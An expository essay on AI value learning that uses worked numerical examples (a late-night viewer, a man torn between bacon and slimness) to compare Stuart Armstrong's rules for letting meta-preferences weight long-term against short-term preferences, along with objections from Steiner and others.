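# Meta-preferences and the weighting of long-term against short-term preferences in value learning

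## Why a value learner must weigh one person's preferences against each other

In AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people want, value learning means having a system infer what a person values instead of giving it a fixed goal. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes value learners as hypothetical AIs that learn human values and then try to act on them, but notes that nobody has a satisfactory definition of human values. In practice, most researchers make do with preferences, which the system infers from a person's choices, ratings or answers to questions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this the preferentist approach and objects that preferences miss much of what human values mean. But even someone who is happy to start from preferences has to deal with the fact that one person's preferences conflict.

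Suppose a woman finishes an episode of a television series at eleven at night. She wants to know what happens next, but she also wants to be rested for work in the morning. A household assistant controls the screen and must either start the next episode or not.

Each of her wants is what the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a partial preference. A partial preference is part of a person's mental model of the world, and it compares situations along one dimension while holding the rest constant. "I would rather know the ending than not" leaves out sleep, and "I would rather be rested than tired" leaves out the story. To make a decision from these preferences, a system needs a weight for each, a number for how much it counts. In *A theory of human values*, Armstrong starts with the simplest method, which is to make each weight proportional to the preference's intensity, multiply each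 preference by its weight, and add the results. He calls the whole procedure synthesis. It produces a single utility function, a rule that gives every outcome one score. He wants one because he expects utility functions to stay stable and a bundle of conflicting wants to drift.

With some invented scores for the woman's evening, the arithmetic looks like this.

| | Story | Rest | Total, equal weights | Total, rest counts triple | Total, story counts triple |
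|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more episodes | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| One more | 6 | 7 | 13 | 27 | 25 |
| Two more | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

If the story and rest count equally, the assistant should play one more episode. If rest counts triple, it should turn the screen off, and if the story counts triple, it should play two more. Her scores for the story and rest are the same in all three cases, so only the weights change what the assistant should do.

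It is not obvious where the weights should come from. A value learner could infer them from her behaviour. If she watches two more episodes on most nights, the story may matter more to her than rest, or rest may matter more and she keeps failing to act on it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 formal result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot learn both how rational an agent is and what it prefers from behaviour alone, without some normative assumption. The learner could also ask her, but people do not always answer honestly, and the phrasing of a question can sway them.

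A person may also have no definite weights for a system to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports the view that people often start with an overall preference and then construct preferences along single dimensions to rationalise it. It quotes Robert Nozick to similar effect: "Reasons do not come with previously assigned weights". On Nozick's account, a person assigns the weights while deciding. A system that acts before she has decided would therefore supply its own weights, however carefully it had observed her.

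The economist Amartya Sen made a related complaint in "Rational Fools" (1977), in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. Economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his view of what should be done and describe what he does. Sen doubted that one ordering could serve all four purposes. The ordering that best predicts how the woman spends her evenings may not reflect how she thinks she should spend them.

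### Preferences about preferences

People can also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or which should prevail. Philosophers also call these second-order or higher-order preferences. The woman might wish she were less tempted by the next episode, or want her wish for sleep to prevail however tempted she is.

The usual starting point is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". According to a Pomona College course page, the paper defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt also defines a narrower kind of second-order desire, the second-order volition, as a desire that a particular first-order desire move one to act.

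He separates the last two with the case of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it. This matters for a value learner because a person can approve of having a desire without wanting anyone to satisfy it. The woman may enjoy being someone who gets lost in a story and still not want the story to keep her up at midnight.

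Frankfurt also compares two addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and wants not to want it. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered whether he wants his craving to move him to act. The wanton may also have conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which one wins. A value learner that looked for such a meta-preference would find none, and could mistakenly attribute one to him.

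Richard Jeffrey gave the idea a formal shape in "Preference among Preferences", the opening article of The Journal of Philosophy's *Preference and Probability* (1974), a double issue. In decision theory of Jeffrey's kind, the things a person ranks are propositions. That she prefers watching (W) to sleeping (S) is itself a proposition, "W pref S", and so it can appear in a ranking like any other. The woman at eleven o'clock may therefore satisfy both of these:

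W pref S

(S pref W) pref (W pref S)

She prefers watching to sleeping, but she would prefer to be someone who preferred sleeping. These preferences are consistent because the first is about how to spend the night and the second is about her own state of mind.

Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, worked with rankings of whole preference orderings. Three ways to spend an evening can be strictly ordered in six ways, and a person can rank those six orderings by how much she would like to have each one. Her actual ordering may come anywhere in that ranking. Sen's version has an advantage for synthesis because the person can compare complete sets of priorities without approving or condemning each want separately.

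Franklin and colleagues connect meta-preferences most directly to the problem of weights. In their account, people have preferences about whether long-term goals or short-term pleasures should win out, and at what cost. Because cost matters, a meta-preference does not always prevail, and they say in a note that a weak one should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. Armstrong has proposed rules for how an endorsement should raise or lower a weight, which *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* illustrates with a man torn between bacon and slimness. Some philosophers, however, deny that higher-order desires have any special authority at all.

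### What "long-term" can mean

A common meta-preference is roughly "my long-term needs take precedence over my short-term desires". Before a system could apply it, someone would have to specify which preferences are long-term, and "long-term" has at least three meanings. It can describe preferences about distant outcomes, such as being healthy at seventy, or preferences that a person has held for years and will probably keep. People also often use it for the preferences they form in a calm moment, away from temptation.

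A preference can be long-lasting, concern the distant future, or be formed calmly, and one smoker can show that these properties don't always occur together. For thirty years she has craved a cigarette after dinner. That preference has lasted, but it concerns only the next ten minutes and isn't calm. One night a television programme about lung disease frightens her, and she wants desperately to live to see her grandchildren grow up. This wish concerns an outcome decades away, but she forms it in a panic and it is gone by the weekend. On Sunday morning, with no craving and plenty of time to think, she decides she would like one cigar at her brother's wedding that afternoon. She has considered the matter calmly, but the preference will be gone by evening.

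An instruction to "put the long term first" would be ambiguous in her case. An assistant that favours distant outcomes would side with the frightened wish, one that favours lasting preferences would keep supplying her with cigarettes, and one that favours calm preferences would make sure there is a cigar at the wedding.

Each meaning has its own problems. Lasting preferences are harder to identify than they look, because tastes change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of favourite childhood activities, the effects of ageing, and sudden changes in adults that no change of belief seems to explain. Calm preferences have a philosophical tradition behind them. In 1989, Richard Arneson defined a person's "ideally considered" preferences as those she would have after thorough deliberation, with full relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The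 encyclopedia objects that there seems to be no easy way to work these out from her actual preferences and circumstances.

More fundamentally, Franklin and colleagues object that the demand for calm is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences show when they are emotional, and for them calm reflection is the wrong way to find those preferences. A designer who defines "long-term" by calmness has therefore already decided part of what the system was supposed to learn.

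### Present bias

Short-term desires have a reputation for being mistakes, and much of that reputation comes from the economics of time. The standard model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, shrinks the value of a good by the same proportion for every unit of delay. If v(A, t₀) is the value of getting A now, its value at a later time t is

v(A, t) = v(A, t₀) / (1 + r)^(t − t₀)

where r is the discount rate. A person who fits this model may be very impatient but never changes her mind merely because time has passed.

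Real people's preferences between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one can reverse when both are further away. The encyclopedia's example is someone who today prefers one apple now to two tomorrow, but also prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50. No constant daily discount rate r allows both preferences. Preferring the single apple today means that one apple is worth more than two apples divided by (1 + r). For the later pair of dates, both sides are also divided by (1 + r)^50, which cancels, so the person would still prefer the single apple. The psychologist George Ainslie and others therefore proposed hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate declines as the delay grows.

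Economists often use a simpler formula that isolates the special pull of the present:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + ...)

Here u₀ is what the person gets today, u₁ what she gets tomorrow, and so on. The factor δ is the ordinary discount for each day of delay. The factor β, when below 1, further discounts everything after today, which is called present bias. With β = 1, the formula reduces to Samuelson's model.

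Suppose a person with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 can have either 10 on a certain day or 15 the day after. A day ahead, both rewards are in the future, so β reduces the 10 to 6 and the 15 to 9, and she plans to wait. When the day comes, the 10 is immediate and counts in full, while the 15 is still worth only 9 to her, so she takes the 10.

With the same numbers, when she plans ahead, β cancels out and she chooses to wait for any later reward above 10. On the day itself, she waits only if 0.6 times the later reward is more than 10, which means a reward above about 16.7. So she will plan to wait for any reward between 10 and about 16.7, but then fail to.

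A value learner that watches only what she does on the day will record that she prefers the 10, while one that asks her the day before will record the opposite. Many economists would call the plan her real preference and β an error, since they take Samuelson's model as the standard of rationality, though Samuelson disavowed any connection between his model and welfare. John Rawls argued that a rational person cares equally about all parts of her life. Derek Parfit replied in effect that her later self may be so weakly connected to her present self that discounting its interests is no more irrational than discounting a stranger's. The formula describes the reversal well, but a designer who sets β to 1 on her behalf is taking a side in that dispute.

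Present bias is also easy to overinterpret. The example covers only three days, so it has little to do with preferences about how life goes over years. A β of 0.6 is also not a meta-preference. She might be ashamed of it, or she might be a wanton about it, never having given it any thought. A smoker who plans to smoke tomorrow and then does so shows no preference reversal, but may still wish she were different.

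### The default weight

On its first evening in a new home, the assistant has none of this information about its owner, but it still has to choose what to do at eleven o'clock. It needs a default weight, which is the weight a system uses before it has evidence of this particular person's meta-preferences. Even playing whatever she last clicked gives some of her preferences more weight than others. Armstrong acknowledges that his own starting rules are deliberate and somewhat arbitrary choices. In *A theory of human values*, he compares them to giving a racing car four wheels, a cockpit and a motor before an AI completes the design, and he allows a person's own meta-preferences to overrule them later.

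The common meta-preference for the long term is a natural candidate for supplying those starting weights, since so many people seem to endorse something like it. But using it as a default for everyone needs a different justification from following a person's own meta-preference. If the woman told her assistant in the afternoon not to start anything after eleven, it refuses her at night on her own authority. If it refuses a man it has never met because most people would want it to, it relies on what other people want and on its designers' judgement that he resembles them, which may be wrong. A commenter on *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* suggests that "I want to be able to follow my illegible whims" is itself a common and strong meta-preference that researchers have not modelled well.

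Even people who put the long term first have seldom said by how much. Given the scores for the woman's evening, the best choice changes from one more episode to none once rest counts twice as much as the story. She may fully agree that her long-term needs come first but have no idea whether she means one and a half times as much or three times as much.

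## Bacon or slimness: how meta-preferences change the weights

In 2016, 2018 and 2019, Stuart Armstrong proposed three rules for how far a meta-preference should move the weight of another preference. He illustrated the 2018 rule with a man who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. The three rules give very different results when applied to this man.

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong gives a man two rewards, one for eating bacon and one for being slim. If he always indulges, the bacon reward is 1 and the slimness reward is 0. If he never does, the values are reversed. A system has evidence that both matter to him. He sometimes eats bacon, but he is sad when he gains weight, is ashamed of his lack of discipline, and sometimes takes steps in advance to stop himself from indulging.

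Armstrong leaves the levels in between open, so the curves and weights from here on are illustrative. Let x be the share of mornings on which the man eats bacon. It brings him x of the bacon reward and 1 − x² of the slimness reward, which means that an occasional rasher barely affects his figure but a daily habit does. If bacon has weight b and slimness has weight s, his total is

U(x) = b·x + s·(1 − x²)

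and this is highest at x = b / 2s. With b = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the best x is 0.6, or bacon about four mornings a week.

Suppose he also believes that "short-term values are less important", one of Armstrong's examples of a meta-preference, and that this belief has a weight of 0.4. Presumably he should now eat less bacon, but how much less depends on which rule is used.

### Strict precedence

Armstrong wrote *Learning (meta-)preferences* (2016) partly in response to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI system learns a reward from a human and assumes that the human knows it. He objected that people often don't, and proposed that the system start from a person's revealed preferences, the ones that fit the person's behaviour, and correct them with a bias term. Only the person's own higher-order preferences determine that term, so nothing counts as a bias unless the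 person regards it as one at some level.

Those higher-order preferences are roughly of two kinds. Some are about unendorsed factors, such as prejudice or worry, that influence a person's decisions although he wishes they didn't. Others are about properties he wants his decisions to have but that they lack, such as consistency over time. Armstrong also allowed for preferences at higher levels. Most people would want their choice between two desserts not to depend on a third, and he illustrates this with a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie over blueberry, learns that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake also lets the other slices affect his choice, and most people would approve of that. A preference one level higher can exempt the guest's choice from the general rule.

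In this scheme a higher-order preference takes precedence over every lower one. Armstrong wrote that one might want to weigh the levels against each other instead, since it is good to avoid procrastination but not at too great a cost to imagination. He assumed strict precedence because it wasn't clear how such a weighting would work. Under strict precedence, a third-order preference for imagination could overrule part of the second-order preference against procrastination.

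If "less important" means that slimness takes priority whenever the two conflict, the 0.4 doesn't matter for the man with the bacon. The best x is 0, because eating any bacon makes him less slim. He would have to give it up completely even if his meta-preference had a weight of 0.01. He only said that short-term values were less important, but under this rule they never take priority.

### Weighted endorsements

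By 2018 Armstrong was aiming for what he called an adequate resolution rather than an elegant one. Such a resolution must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and it must give any strong value or meta-value a strong influence on the result unless the person's other values strongly oppose it. Strict precedence would have trouble meeting the second condition, because the man's desire for bacon is his strongest single value but would have no influence.

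The 2018 rule gives every value a weight. Armstrong's weights run from 0 to 100 and are divided by 100 here. Each value also has an endorsement, between −1 and 1, for every reward and every other value. The man's belief about short-term values has an endorsement of −1 for his liking for bacon.

A negative endorsement of something is different from a positive endorsement of its opposite. Someone who decides "I'm not worried about my weight" wants slimness to count for less, but he has not started wanting to be fat. Armstrong therefore lets a negative endorsement reduce a positive weight to zero but no further.

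To apply the endorsements, a system puts all the values in some order and works through them. The first keeps its original weight. Each later value starts from its own weight, and the system adds the adjusted weight of every earlier value multiplied by that value's endorsement of it. If the result is below zero, it becomes zero. Armstrong warns in the post that some of its formulas did not display properly, so the version here is a reconstruction from his description in words:

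W′(v) = max(0, W(v) + Σ W′(u)·θ(u, v))

W is the original weight, W′ is the adjusted weight, θ(u, v) is u's endorsement of v, and the sum covers every value u that comes before v in a given order. The system repeats the calculation for every possible order and averages the results.

The man's three values can be ordered in six ways. In three of these orders, his meta-preference comes before his liking for bacon and cuts its weight from 0.6 to 0.2. In the other three it comes after, and the weight stays at 0.6, so the average weight for bacon is 0.4. The weight for slimness is 0.5 in every order, so the best x is now 0.4, or just under three mornings a week.

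In a simple case like this, the averaging halves a meta-preference's effect, because the meta-preference comes before its target in half of all orders. A weight of 0.4 and an endorsement of −1 therefore produce a cut of 0.2 rather than 0.4. Armstrong introduced the averaging to deal with circular endorsements, but it makes a large difference here even though this man has no circular endorsements.

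### From the top down

The 2019 research agenda drops the averaging for ordinary cases. Charlie Steiner summarises the procedure in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019). A system sorts a person's partial preferences by level and combines them one level at a time, starting with the highest meta-preferences. It updates its procedure after each level, so the combined preferences at one level raise or lower the weights of those at the level below.

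A higher level only adjusts the lower one and does not have to override it, which is how this differs from the 2016 approach. Armstrong's example is that a vague desire to fit some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. The agenda does not specify a formula for raising and lowering weights. If the man's meta-preference simply subtracts its full weight of 0.4 from the weight of bacon, 0.2 is left, and the best x is 0.2. If the meta-preference had a weight of only 0.1, bacon would keep 0.5.

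| Rule | Weight of bacon | Best x | Mornings a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No meta-preference | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 2018, averaged over all orders | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 2019, full subtraction | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 2016, strict precedence | overruled | 0 | 0 |

"Short-term values are less important" applies to the man's liking for bacon, but also to his liking for films, long baths and every other small pleasure. Subtraction takes 0.4 off the weight of each one, so all his pleasures with weights below 0.4 no longer count, while a craving with a weight of 3 hardly changes. That may be the reverse of what he wanted, if his strong cravings were what worried him.

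The result also depends on how finely the system divides his wants. Suppose that instead of one liking for bacon at 0.6, it records a liking for the taste of bacon at 0.3 and a liking for a hot breakfast at 0.3. Full subtraction now reduces both to zero, and he gets no bacon. Armstrong expects machine learning to group similar preferences before it combines them, so this grouping would partly determine how much effect a meta-preference has. Multiplying instead of subtracting would avoid the problem. If short-term values counted half, bacon would total 0.3 whether the system had recorded one liking or two.

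### Endorsements that go in a circle

When meta-preferences refer to each other, there may be no top level to start from. Suppose the man also values being disciplined, again with a weight of 0.4. He wants to be disciplined because he puts the long term first, and he puts the long term first because that is what disciplined people do, so each value fully endorses the other. If a system added these endorsements repeatedly, both weights would grow without limit, and the system would decide against bacon after the second round.

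Averaging over orders prevents this, because in any one order each value can only affect the values after it. If discipline comes first and bacon last, discipline raises his meta-preference to 0.8, which is enough to eliminate bacon. But in most orders at least one link in the chain has no effect. The average weight of bacon over all orders is about 0.37, only slightly below the 0.4 it had before he valued discipline.

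Disapproval can also be circular. Suppose he has a wish to follow his whims, with a weight of 0.3, instead of the wish for discipline, and that this wish and his belief about short-term values each endorse the other at −1. Bacon now averages 0.45. The wish to follow his whims helps bacon only indirectly, by weakening the belief that lowers bacon's weight.

Armstrong sets every value's endorsement of itself to zero, which removes the simplest kind of circularity. He mentions more sophisticated tools, such as Scott Aaronson's "eigenmorality", but chooses the averaging because it always produces an answer. The 2019 agenda avoids circularity by requiring each meta-preference to refer only to those below it, and leaves circular meta-preferences as an open problem.

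Many people object to being told what they want, and may reject any account of their values because a machine produced it. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong compares this to a Gödel statement, which refers to its own status within a formal system and cannot be settled by that system. He expects people in general to reject or want to change whatever the synthesis assigns them. He considers this circular meta-preference perfectly fine but has no way to include it. A default is especially likely to provoke this reaction, since a system would apply it before the person had said anything.

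### Putting bacon and slimness on one scale

The numbers so far are based on the assumption that one unit of bacon and one unit of slimness are equal in value, but nothing in the man's preferences guarantees this. Multiplying a utility function by any positive number leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, so a system has to choose the scales of two utility functions before adding them. Armstrong mentions in the 2018 post that endorsements raise this problem, but he sets it aside.

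The result of subtraction depends on the units of the reward. Suppose a designer rescales the bacon reward to run from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1. To describe the same man, the weight of bacon must now be 6 instead of 0.6. His meta-preference still subtracts 0.4, leaving 5.6, which is 0.56 on the old scale. He may now eat bacon on 56% of mornings instead of 20%, even though only the units have changed. A multiplying rule would give the same answer on either scale.

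The obvious remedy is to give every preference a standard scale. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong says he has failed to find a way to do this with all the formal properties one would want. He currently uses mean-max normalisation, which gives the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the average outcome a utility of 0. For the bacon reward, if every x from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 1/2 and the best is 1, so the system multiplies the reward by 2. For slimness, the average is 2/3 and the best is 1, so it multiplies by 3. The best x is then b / (3s) instead of b / (2s), and with the man's original weights it falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

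This shift is the same size as the one his meta-preference produced under the 2018 rule, but in this calculation he has no meta-preference. Someone who saw only the recommendation could not tell whether the system had respected his belief about the long term or merely rescaled his rewards.

Mean-max normalisation also depends on which outcomes go into the average. If the shop only sells enough bacon for half the mornings, x can't exceed 0.5. When the system averages over the remaining outcomes, the factors become 4 for bacon and 12 for slimness, and the best x falls from 0.4 to 0.2, even though 0.4 is still available. Removing options he would not have taken has changed what the system recommends, which is the mistake in the Morgenbesser joke. A designer could prevent this by averaging over all possible worlds, as Armstrong's definition suggests, but would then have to specify how likely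 each world is.

Armstrong's other idea is to take the scale from the person. A system would observe how people trade one preference against another in many situations and fit a general exchange rate to the results. This is more respectful than a formula, but the rate depends on when the system measures it. With the present bias of β = 0.6 from the earlier example, slimness keeps only 0.6 of its weight at the breakfast table, so the man's choices there imply a best x of 1, while his plans the evening before imply a best x of 0.6. A designer who wants to use his exchange rate therefore has to decide which of the two rates is really his, which is largely the question the meta-preference was supposed to settle.

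Adding up comparisons can go wrong even when they all have the same strength. In *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* (2019), Armstrong abandons his earlier method of normalising preferences and adding them. In his example, with breakfasts substituted for his lettered outcomes, the man prefers porridge to both a single rasher and a full fry-up, and prefers the single rasher to the fry-up and two other breakfasts. Each preference has a weight of 1, and gives half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser. Porridge wins twice and gets 1. The single rasher wins three times and loses once, and also gets 1. They tie, although he prefers porridge to the rasher. If the system asks him about one more breakfast that he likes less than the rasher, the rasher comes out ahead.

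Armstrong's replacement treats each preference as a claim about the gap between two outcomes, and looks for utilities that fit all of the claims as well as possible. Where each preference compares just two outcomes, the system minimises

Σ wᵢ·(wᵢ − [U(better) − U(worse)])²

where wᵢ is the weight of preference i. The weight appears twice because Armstrong thinks that for humans it usually measures both how much better one outcome is and how much the person cares about getting their order right. In the breakfast example this puts porridge 4/3 above the fry-up, with the single rasher halfway between, and further questions about other breakfasts no longer push the rasher up.

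The method still can't weigh outcomes against each other when no chain of comparisons connects them. If the man has compared breakfasts with breakfasts and waistlines with waistlines, but never a breakfast with a waistline, there is no information about the relative value of the two groups. Armstrong gives both groups the same average. This yields an answer, but acting on a wish to put the long term first requires the missing comparison.

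*A theory of human values* separates preferences about the world from identity preferences, which are about what kind of person one is. It combines identity preferences with a smooth minimum instead of a sum. This is a softened version of taking the lowest score, so the least satisfied preference counts most. If the man sees himself as both disciplined and someone who enjoys his food, and the system uses the plain minimum of x and 1 − x², the best x is about 0.62, where the two scores are equal. Changing the weight is less natural with a minimum, and Armstrong suggests moving a preference's zero point to make it more or less important. Adding 0.3 to the bacon score, so that it looks better satisfied than it is, lowers the best x to about 0.47. Armstrong is willing to let a meta-preference reduce an ordinary preference to nothing, but is less sure about doing this to part of someone's identity.

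*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects a premise of the whole exercise, that rational agency amounts to maximising expected utility. This is one of several assumptions it wants researchers to give up. Armstrong answers in the interview that a utility function can represent almost any pattern of preferences, even one that depends on the order in which a person meets his options, as long as someone explicitly includes the pattern. He grants that something may be lost in practice when a system constructs the function. The sums above suggest that some of this loss occurs in the scale.

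### Steiner's objections

Steiner likes Armstrong's outline more than most proposals for value learning, but thinks it has too many parts designed by hand. He compares it to early image recognition, where researchers tried for years to build in features and reasoning steps that humans could understand, but eventually succeeded with much larger models that had more computing power and almost no such features. The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew this "bitter lesson" from the history of AI. Steiner suspects that sorted levels, endorsements and normalised weights may be the wrong sort of thing to design, and that researchers would do better to first find out how a large model could learn human values, just as an engineer studies water and concrete before designing a dam.

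Armstrong responds to the same objection in the Future of Life Institute interview, arguing that the bitter lesson comes from problems where researchers can check the result. An image classifier is right or wrong, so they can find and remove hand-made features that do harm. Nobody has a correct set of human values to check a synthesis against, and having one would more or less solve the problem. His restrictions are meant to exclude disasters, such as a drastic oversimplification of what someone wants, and he does not think that more data alone would exclude these. He agrees that people should test the synthesis extensively.

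The reply is convincing about why a designer has to supply some assumptions, but it gives less support to the particular assumptions in the bacon example. No amount of data about bacon will show that averaging over orders is right and full subtraction is wrong, which is also a reason to doubt that either is right.

Steiner's worry about meta-reasoning is more damaging to the use of meta-preferences as weights. People, he writes, "often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented", and each further step of it makes him trust an AI system less. For example, many people would agree that the long term should always come first, but a system that acted on this would override every conflicting short-term preference, such as wanting dessert. He thinks Armstrong's scheme would work very well if people could reliably supply principles for combining their preferences, but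 that they can't. He also suspects that much of the difficulty is hidden in extracting partial preferences, because a system would also need to extract the mental model that a person is using.

Weights give some protection against bad principles. Under the 2018 and 2019 rules, a strong liking for dessert can still count despite a casual remark about the long term. A few months earlier, in the comments on *A theory of human values*, a critic had argued that many people's meta-preferences are terrible. Armstrong answered that in those cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the meta-preferences. But someone then has to decide which meta-preferences are bad. The man presumably thinks his are fine, so the judgement has to come from his other preferences or from the designer. If it comes from the designer, the meta-preference no longer sets the weights.

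In the discussion under Steiner's post, a commenter argues that ordinary machine learning methods could handle much of this. The system would collect every plausible interpretation of what a person has said, construct cases on which those interpretations disagree, and ask about them. This would work quite well for the man with the bacon. By "less important" he might mean subtracting 0.4, counting by half, or never winning. Subtraction and strict precedence would both eliminate a pleasure with a weight of 0.2, while halving would leave it at 0.1. The system would learn more by asking whether he wants to give up his evening square of chocolate than by asking another general question about his values. Steiner doubts that people can reliably say what they value even when prompted, especially about situations far from everyday life. Eating chocolate is an everyday matter, so the method has a better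 chance here than with the distant futures that mostly concern Steiner.

### What Armstrong says about defaults

None of the three rules explicitly favours long-term preferences by default. Armstrong comes closest to such a default in the Future of Life Institute interview, but his wording is not entirely clear. He first says that the synthesis is "not particularly over-weighting long-term preferences versus short term preferences". In the next sentence he says that it would prioritise long-term preferences but not exclude short-term ones, which does sound like a default. He then explains that wanting to be thin does not necessarily take priority over wanting cake, but that people's meta-preferences often favour the long term, and that including these will shift the default balance towards it.

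The explanation makes most sense if the starting balance is neutral and each person's own meta-preferences move it. On that reading, the balance doesn't shift for someone who has never thought about whether their long-term preferences should prevail. Armstrong doesn't estimate how large the shift would usually be, and gives no evidence for "often".

His rules do contain other assumptions about time. The 2018 rule replaces a value's present weight with an average of the weights the person is expected to give it in future, provided the AI system has not unduly influenced that person. Armstrong suggests multiplying the importance of each successive day by 0.999, so a day nearly three years ahead counts a little over a third as much as today. The averaging favours preferences that last, which aren't necessarily about distant outcomes.

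Armstrong describes how this could count against slimness. Someone may be committed to seeing himself as a disciplined person who will overcome his short-term weaknesses. The AI system can predict that he will find dieting unpleasant, give up, and then adopt a more forgiving picture of himself. The expected weight of slimness is therefore low, even if its weight today is high. If slimness's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and bacon's is 0.4 after the averaged meta-preference is applied, the best x is 0.67. He would eat more bacon than he did before he told the system that short-term values were less important. He may also turn out to want slimness for the sake of something else, such as health or status, in which case its weight should move to that.

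Getting the weights exactly right may not matter much. In the interview, Armstrong compares mixtures of two moral theories in proportions of 45 to 55, 50 to 50 and 55 to 45. A powerful AI system might produce very different worlds from them, but he argues that if one is acceptable, the others should be too, because people's own views are not that precise. The bacon example partly supports his argument. With slimness at 0.5, the man loses half the square of the error when the system chooses the wrong x. If his best x is 0.6, he loses 0.08 out of a possible 0.68 when the system picks 0.2, but only 0.02 when it picks 0.4. If his best x is 0.2, he also loses only 0.02 when the system picks 0.4. So when a system doesn't know whether a person has the meta-preference, a moderate default is a decent hedge.

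But Armstrong's standard of adequacy is mainly about avoiding disasters, and neither answer here would be a disaster. If a household assistant allowed the man bacon once a week when he wanted it four times, the mistake would not ruin his life, though he would be right to complain.

### A default as a prior

The 2018 rule gives a weight of zero to any value on which a person has no current opinion. If a newly installed assistant used zero until the man spoke up, it would be assuming that he had no opinion when it only didn't know what he thought.

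An alternative, which Armstrong does not propose, is to treat the default as a prior, a starting estimate that counts as a certain amount of evidence and gives way as real evidence comes in. Suppose that the assistant starts by taking 0.3 off the weight of every short-term preference, and that this default is worth k answers from the person himself. After n answers, each of which states how large he thinks the reduction should be, the estimate is

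(k × 0.3 + the sum of his answers) / (k + n)

Let k be 4. Before he answers anything, bacon has a weight of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If he then says that his short-term wants should count in full, which is an answer of 0, the reduction falls to 1.2 / 5 = 0.24 and bacon rises to 0.36. If he gives that answer sixteen times, the reduction falls to 1.2 / 20 = 0.06 and bacon rises to 0.54, close to the full weight of 0.6 that he wants.

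Sixteen is a lot of repetitions, and whether requiring them is sensible depends on the basis for setting k to 4. In the simplest statistical model, with normally distributed and independent errors, k is the variance of one person's answers around their real view divided by the variance of real views between people, so a default should be strong only where people are alike. If a person's answers typically miss their real view by 0.2 and people's real views typically differ by 0.1, k is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4. If people's real views differ by 0.2, k is only 1, and a single answer of 0 would already halve the reduction to 0.15.

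The scale also has to allow negative answers. Someone who thinks he neglects the present might want his short-term preferences to count for more than their ordinary weight. If the lowest answer he can give is 0, his answers can weaken the default but never reverse it. Sixteen replies to an identically worded question also amount to fewer than sixteen independent pieces of evidence, since whatever distorted the first probably distorted the rest.

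Steiner's criticism affects k, though he does not discuss this. The less reliably people report their own meta-preferences, the larger k becomes and the more the default decides. If an individual's answers typically miss by 0.4 while people still differ by only 0.1, k is 16, and after sixteen answers of 0 the assistant still takes off 0.15. But if the default of 0.3 comes from asking many people whether their long-term wants should prevail, it has the same weakness. Random errors cancel out in a large sample, but if most people overstate how much they want the long term to win, the default will include that overstatement no matter how many are asked.

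## Another year of life or death at a hundred: when the meta-preference is not yet formed

A default that gives way to a person's own answers is only useful if the person already has a view to report. In *Humans are not agents*, Armstrong describes someone who has no such view. Suppose she is forty and prefers not to live beyond a hundred. She also wants to be alive next year, and she will predictably want the same thing every year for as long as she lives. A system that grants each year's wish will keep her alive forever, while one that holds her to her general preference will have to let her die at a hundred, even though she will then want another year.

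Her meta-preferences might settle which wish should prevail. But Armstrong points out that people's meta-preferences are often unformed or half formed, and that the framing of a question can influence them. He supposes that someone else arranges the woman's diary and must send her to one of two philosophers. Professor R. T. Long will advise her to follow her long-term preferences, and Paul Kurtz her short-term ones. She will argue for a while with whichever she meets first, then accept his advice and keep to it no matter whom she meets later, so the scheduler cannot avoid influencing which preferences she follows.

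The scheduler is trying to satisfy her preferences but also decides what they will be. Armstrong expects AI systems to be in this position often if they help people while still learning what those people want. The compulsory meeting is less artificial than it sounds, since an assistant that asks her about the matter has to word the question somehow.

A commenter under the post asks why living forever counts as the short-term preference. The answer is that it results from applying "live till tomorrow" to every day. But the label is as ambiguous here as it was for the smoker. At forty, her wish to die at a hundred concerns the more distant outcome, but her wish for another year is at least as lasting, because it returns every year, and she may be calm when she forms it. Someone in the same discussion adds that in "my long term needs take precedence over my short term desires", the choice between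 "needs" and "desires" already expresses a meta-preference, since formally both are preferences, so a scheduler could favor Long merely by using those words.

### When asking creates the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same difficulty with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child adopts the parent's answer as his reward function, the rule that scores how well he does. Banking is easier, so he can score 10 if his goal is to be a banker but only 1 if it is to be a doctor. Whether he learns anything by asking depends on how his parents' answers are related.

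If his parents always agree, either one can tell him something that was true before he asked. The paper calls this kind of learning process uninfluenceable. Formally,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is what the agent has done and observed, and the sum covers every possible world μ. The world alone determines which reward function is right, and the agent's questions only help it to work out which world it is in.

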